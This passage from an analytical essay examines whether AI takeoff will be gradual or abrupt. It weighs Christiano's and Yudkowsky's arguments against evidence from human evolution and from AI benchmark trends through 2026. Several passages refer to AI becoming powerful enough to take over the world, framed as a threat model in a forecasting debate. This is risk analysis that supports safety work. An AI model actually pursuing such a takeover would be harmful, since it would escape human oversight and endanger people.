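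Pope estimates that, at two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. These inputs are guesses, and one update to a brain is hard to compare with one generation of selection, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the inputs were far off. Pope concludes that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already use most of their computing power to train large systems, rather than discarding nearly everything those systems learn to make one small change to the design.

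This supports Christiano's conclusion in a different way, and suggests how selection for culture might have made the jump less abrupt. A breeder who wanted culture would have tried to remove the bottleneck early, while our ancestors' brains were still small and they had less to pass on.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit calls Pope's history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals already pass on much besides genes, through teaching, imitation, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in certain brain areas, and Kulveit takes them as a sign of a large capacity for imitation, though neuroscientists dispute how much they contribute to it. He asks why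 animals hadn't already passed on more learning if doing so was so valuable and so easy, a question that doesn't depend on the role of mirror neurons.

He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. Suppose every animal with a certain skill has two pupils. If each pupil has a 45 percent chance of learning it, 100 skilled animals leave 90 in the next generation and about 12 after twenty generations. With a 55 percent chance, they leave 110 in the next generation and about 670 after twenty. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about nuclear fission, where a reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average.

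Such a threshold is a problem for premise 2 because a breeder could raise the monkeys' copying ability smoothly and their culture could still take off abruptly. The objection about different skills applies here too, because easy skills would pass the threshold long before hard ones.

Kulveit doesn't claim that this is what happened. He points out that genes and culture have since shaped each other for around ten thousand generations, which hides most of the evidence about the start. Human children learn from others far better than young chimps do, but that ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause, just as a chihuahua's harmlessness tells us little about the wolves it descends from. Like Pope, Kulveit distrusts strong conclusions from human evolution, and he thinks we understand the transition too poorly to rule out that it was discontinuous or that AI could go through a similar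 discontinuity.

### How brains grew

Pope's claim that brains improved smoothly can be partly tested against fossils, although brain size is only a rough guide to ability. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 skulls from the human line, repeating each analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertainty. They found that brains grew gradually relative to body size within species, and grew faster in later species. This contradicts the older view that brains grew in short bursts between long standstills.

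Other work describes a less even record. In their review *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) cite an analysis in which brain volume alternates between periods of no growth and periods of growth, the first of which began about 2 million years ago. They also use the review to promote their own theory that shrinking prey drove human evolution. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reports a steep increase in relative brain size when the genus *Homo* appeared, around 2.5 million years ago. The disagreement may be partly about scale, since another analysis in Ben-Dor and Barkai's review finds a gradual trend that breaks up into separate episodes at finer resolution.

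According to Ben‐Dor and Barkai, the number of steps in making a stone tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. By their dates, brains had already been growing, on and off, for more than a million years. This delay would be expected either if better brains achieve little until they cross a threshold or if culture was the bottleneck, so it doesn't favor Yudkowsky over Pope. The delay also depends on how tools are measured, since toolmakers had begun to get more cutting edge from a given weight of stone much earlier.

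It is also uncertain whether evolution was selecting for larger brains during this period. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of evolution against the shapes of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. For the main change in the braincase on the line to modern humans, random drift received 96 percent of the statistical support and steady selection in one direction less than 4 percent. However, steady selection fitted the main trends better before the method applied its penalty for complicated models. The researchers also had few time steps to compare, and they measured the outside of the skull.

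González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reaches a similar result with a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human line. In the model, brains expand because their development is genetically linked to that of ovarian follicles, rather than because selection directly favors larger brains. The link appears when individuals face a challenging environment and, apparently, have cumulative culture. This complicates Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that larger brains must have led to enough extra offspring to outweigh their biological burdens, since a burdensome organ can grow because it is tied to another trait that selection favors.

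If either result holds up, premise 1 applies even to the period when our ancestors' brains tripled in size. But premise 2 would then be harder to test, because the growth of human brains would not show how fast intelligence improves when selection favors it directly.

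## Do AI developers select for usefulness, and does that make progress gradual?

AI development might show how fast intelligence improves when a process selects for it, even if fossils never do. That depends on premise 3, that AI developers select for usefulness all along. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs.

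One reason for doubt is that researchers overlook or dismiss good ideas. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field of AI dismissed neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced systems. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers have humans to copy, but he notes that they have learned little from this about how intelligence works.

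An overlooked idea need not cause a jump when someone finds it. Other fields overlook ideas too, and AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare. Ngo replies that AI is unusual because people design only the outline of a modern system, and an automatic training procedure fills in the rest. Progress therefore depends on computing power as well as ideas, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. If computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will make progress smoother. If the two work best together, an idea found late may cause a bigger jump, because more computing power is available to apply it. Ngo guesses that computing power could substitute for ideas when researchers built specialist knowledge into their systems by hand, but that the two may now work best together.

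An idea found later doesn't always bring a bigger jump, though. Suppose computing power quadruples every year and a new idea makes any amount of it four times as effective. The idea is then worth one year of progress, whenever someone finds it. It is worth more later only if its benefit grows with scale. For example, if it makes a very large system sixteen times as effective, it is worth two years at that scale.

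Ngo also worries that training may not reward usefulness. Developers want useful systems, but they can train only on what they can measure, and may have to hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. He gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. He calls this problem capabilities misspecification. It threatens premise 3 because if training doesn't select for usefulness, then by Christiano's premise 4 usefulness could change very fast.

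However, companies select again when they decide which systems to sell and build on. Ngo also mentions that usefulness may rise smoothly even if researchers miss important ideas, because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. A system that does only part of a job is therefore still worth paying for, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive.

### Does the reply fail with 85 percent probability?

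A commenter on Ngo's post combined this 30 percent with the 50 percent Ngo gave on his other question, whether simple changes would make chimps much better at culture. If Christiano's reply needs a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, its chance of holding is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent. The commenter asked why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

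Ngo answered that his post was four levels deep in an argument. The original claim is that AI will improve itself very fast. The human case is used to support that claim, Christiano disputes that support, and Ngo disputes Christiano's reply. Ngo said that at each level we become less sure that we are arguing about the right thing, so a good point at the fourth level should not change our view of the original claim very much.

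The calculation has other weaknesses. Ngo said that his two questions are closely linked, and unless they are independent, his estimates imply only that the reply has a 70 to 100 percent chance of failing. Other commenters pointed out that simple changes with large effects in chimps would suggest that similar changes exist for AI, which is a reason to expect a *fast* takeoff. The person who did the calculation then tentatively agreed that Ngo had put too much weight on the chimp question.

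Shah thought that Ngo's question about AI developers also missed the point, because what matters is the target of selection, not the selector's skill. Even if people were as bad at improving AI as evolution would be, he would expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept selecting systems for usefulness. He found it odd to expect bigger jumps from less capable researchers, since deep understanding made nuclear weapons possible. Ngo replied that researchers can be clever enough to make a breakthrough but still take a long time to notice it, while unused computing power builds up.

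Shah's point rules out jumps that happen because nobody was selecting for an ability, but a jump could still happen because somebody finds a large improvement late. Evolution changes a design a little at a time, so fitness usually moves in small steps. Engineers can change a great deal at once, so premise 4 is less secure for them than for evolution.

### Would an investor have backed early humans?

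Yudkowsky also argued that selecting for usefulness might itself lead people to neglect general intelligence. In a second conversation, held in late 2021 and published in February 2022, he and Christiano discussed an investor who owns cheetahs and wants them to run faster. Unlike natural selection, the investor can copy other species. Yudkowsky said the investor would envy falcons, not early humans. General intelligence did nothing for speed until humans had enough of it to build fast vehicles, and humans were still not the fastest animals a thousand years ago. Investors in AI might likewise pay for profitable specialized machines and ignore general AI until it was nearly powerful enough to take over.

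Christiano accepted most of the comparison, in which engineers who build profitable robots are like the selection that produced faster cheetahs, and engineers who work on general AI are like the selection that produced smarter humans. He objected that the story has no counterpart to AI research itself. A mediocre general AI could help engineers design better robots and better AI, whereas an early human could not help natural selection design a better cheetah. Such an AI would attract huge investment for this help even if it performed poorly as a robot. For him, the important question was whether it would arrive only an hour before an AI that could take over the world, or two years before. His best guess was years.

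Yudkowsky thought that by the time an AI could replace humans at designing robots, the world would be about to end or would already have ended. He also doubted that money spent on factory robots would do much to advance general AI, which he considered a different branch of technology.

Christiano and Yudkowsky then disagreed about whether general intelligence became useful so late for our ancestors. Christiano thinks the kind of brain that does science is also very good at controlling a body, and that humans far surpass most other animals in dexterity, navigation and planning their movements. He predicted that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant without using tools, probably after some practice. Yudkowsky found this strange, and pointed out that an unarmed person should not wrestle a chimpanzee. Christiano replied that chimps have nearly as good a brain as we do, and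 that other animals' advantages come from their bodies. He admitted that he knew little about animal movement and might change his mind. If Christiano is right, general intelligence was useful from early on, and an investor would have had a reason to improve it.

General AI attracted huge investment while it was still unreliable, partly because it could write code. Investors have not treated it as the cheetah owner would have treated early humans. This supports Christiano's claim that mediocre general AI would be worth paying for, but it doesn't show how long general AI will stay mediocre.

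### One training run and the whole field

A language model can make the kind of jump that Christiano allows for within a single training run. Training aims to reduce the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task changes abruptly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will finish 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Someone who tracked only how often the model finished the task might think it had suddenly acquired a new ability.

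In a passage of "Takeoff speeds" that he discussed with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that the pursuit of profit makes progress across the field more gradual. If someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered that evolution, too, could make a *Homo erectus* before it made a human. Christiano's argument assumes that half the training provides a good part of the value, which is not true if there is a threshold between half and full training.

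Mathematics scores from 2026 show that progress can look more sudden at one company than across the field. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and that its Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent a few months later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 percent, so Fable 5 raised the best score in the field by only about 13 points. Anthropic had also released three other Opus models in between, so its own rise may not have been a single leap.

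### EfficientZero

In 2021 Yudkowsky described the EfficientZero result, if true, as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier system MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, although it seemed to reach a higher standard.

Comparing frame counts suggested a gain of up to 2,000-fold, but the systems being compared didn't play equally well. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its performance. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so he didn't find another fourfold gain shocking. He also noted that the previous record for learning from so few frames was held by SPR, a system from a small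 academic group, rather than by MuZero. EfficientZero roughly combined SPR's better way of predicting the game with MuZero's search through possible moves.

Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the discussion, asked why a gain estimated at fourfold should trouble Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. DeepMind then published similar results, so it seemed less likely that outsiders had overtaken a major laboratory. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a point. He added that even jerky progress will look slow in most weeks, so he expected to lose small points often and win larger ones every year or two. Christiano agreed that one case should not change anyone's view much.

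The episode is a weak test of premise 4 because few people had been trying to improve this measure, so Christiano's view would have allowed a large jump. Ngo objected that DeepMind considered both Atari and learning from little data important for general AI, so its lack of effort suggests that developers neglect things that matter. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value.

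Christiano agreed that his view depends on the most powerful AI coming from a crowded, well-funded line of research. Big applications from clever ideas in neglected areas would seriously challenge it. A commenter on the transcript objected that we can draw the boundaries of a field after the fact. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. The same commenter suggested that a new idea usually changes the rate of progress rather than its level, since its first version is often only slightly better than what already exists.

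### AI progress since 2024

Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, fit that suggestion well. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. The first new record-holder, o1-mini, scored about 4 points above the old trend. That is roughly eight months of progress at the old rate, but still within the range that Epoch's model of the old trend allows.

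So the new method produced no clear jump, but it more than doubled the rate of progress. Extending the old trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the actual record was 174. The difference equals more than four years of progress at the old rate, and it built up over about two years without any single large advance. A forecast based on the old trend can therefore be far too low even when progress is continuous.

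The cause of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and says it roughly coincides with their rise and with more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also mentions a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of task length, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same progress would appear as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

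Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. Epoch's trend, fitted before the release, predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent chance that the next record would fall between roughly 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the upper edge of the expected range, about five months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts was counting jumps of more than ten years of progress. That threshold is hard to apply to AI, because ten years of progress at the current rate would be 140 points, and a much smaller jump could still be dangerous.

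Developers compete on many of the benchmarks in the index, so they are at least indirectly targeting it. All 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, as we would expect if Christiano is right that AI research would be crowded. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days.

A high score is still not the same as usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

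The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness in premise 3's sense. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent. Companies want AI that can do paid work, whether or not they train for this test.

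Overall, the success rate doubled about every three months. The last step, from 21 to 41 percent, is the closest thing to a jump in a measure of usefulness, but whether to call it one depends on the scale. Measured in doublings, it was about one, which is fast growth but not much of a jump. In percentage points, it was larger than all the earlier progress since the index began.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, says leading models scored below 1 percent when it came out in March 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a comfortable lead by the summer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Nobody could have trained for this test before it existed, but it quickly became a prominent goal. Scores rose extremely fast, but it is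 hard to call the rise a discontinuity, because the test is only eight months old and scores began near zero, so there was no past trend to break.

### Research automation and world output

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that much depends on when AI starts to improve itself. Christiano argues that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between them might be a month. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale.

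A mediocre stage seems to have arrived. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In late November, though, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, but we can't tell from either statement how long the mediocre stage will last.

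World output still grows by about 3 percent a year, so the economy does not yet show a takeoff in Christiano's sense. But two more years at that rate followed by two years at about 37 percent would double output in four years, so the warning could be shorter than four years. Christiano expected AI to raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year when it was very powerful but not yet powerful enough to double output annually.

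Ordinary growth today is not evidence against Christiano, who did not say this stage would have begun by 2026, or against Yudkowsky, who expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. He argues that people could already double output by opening borders and building more houses, but the law prevents this, and it would also stop an AI from building the houses. AI's usefulness, as buyers measure it, could therefore rise quickly for years with little effect on world output.
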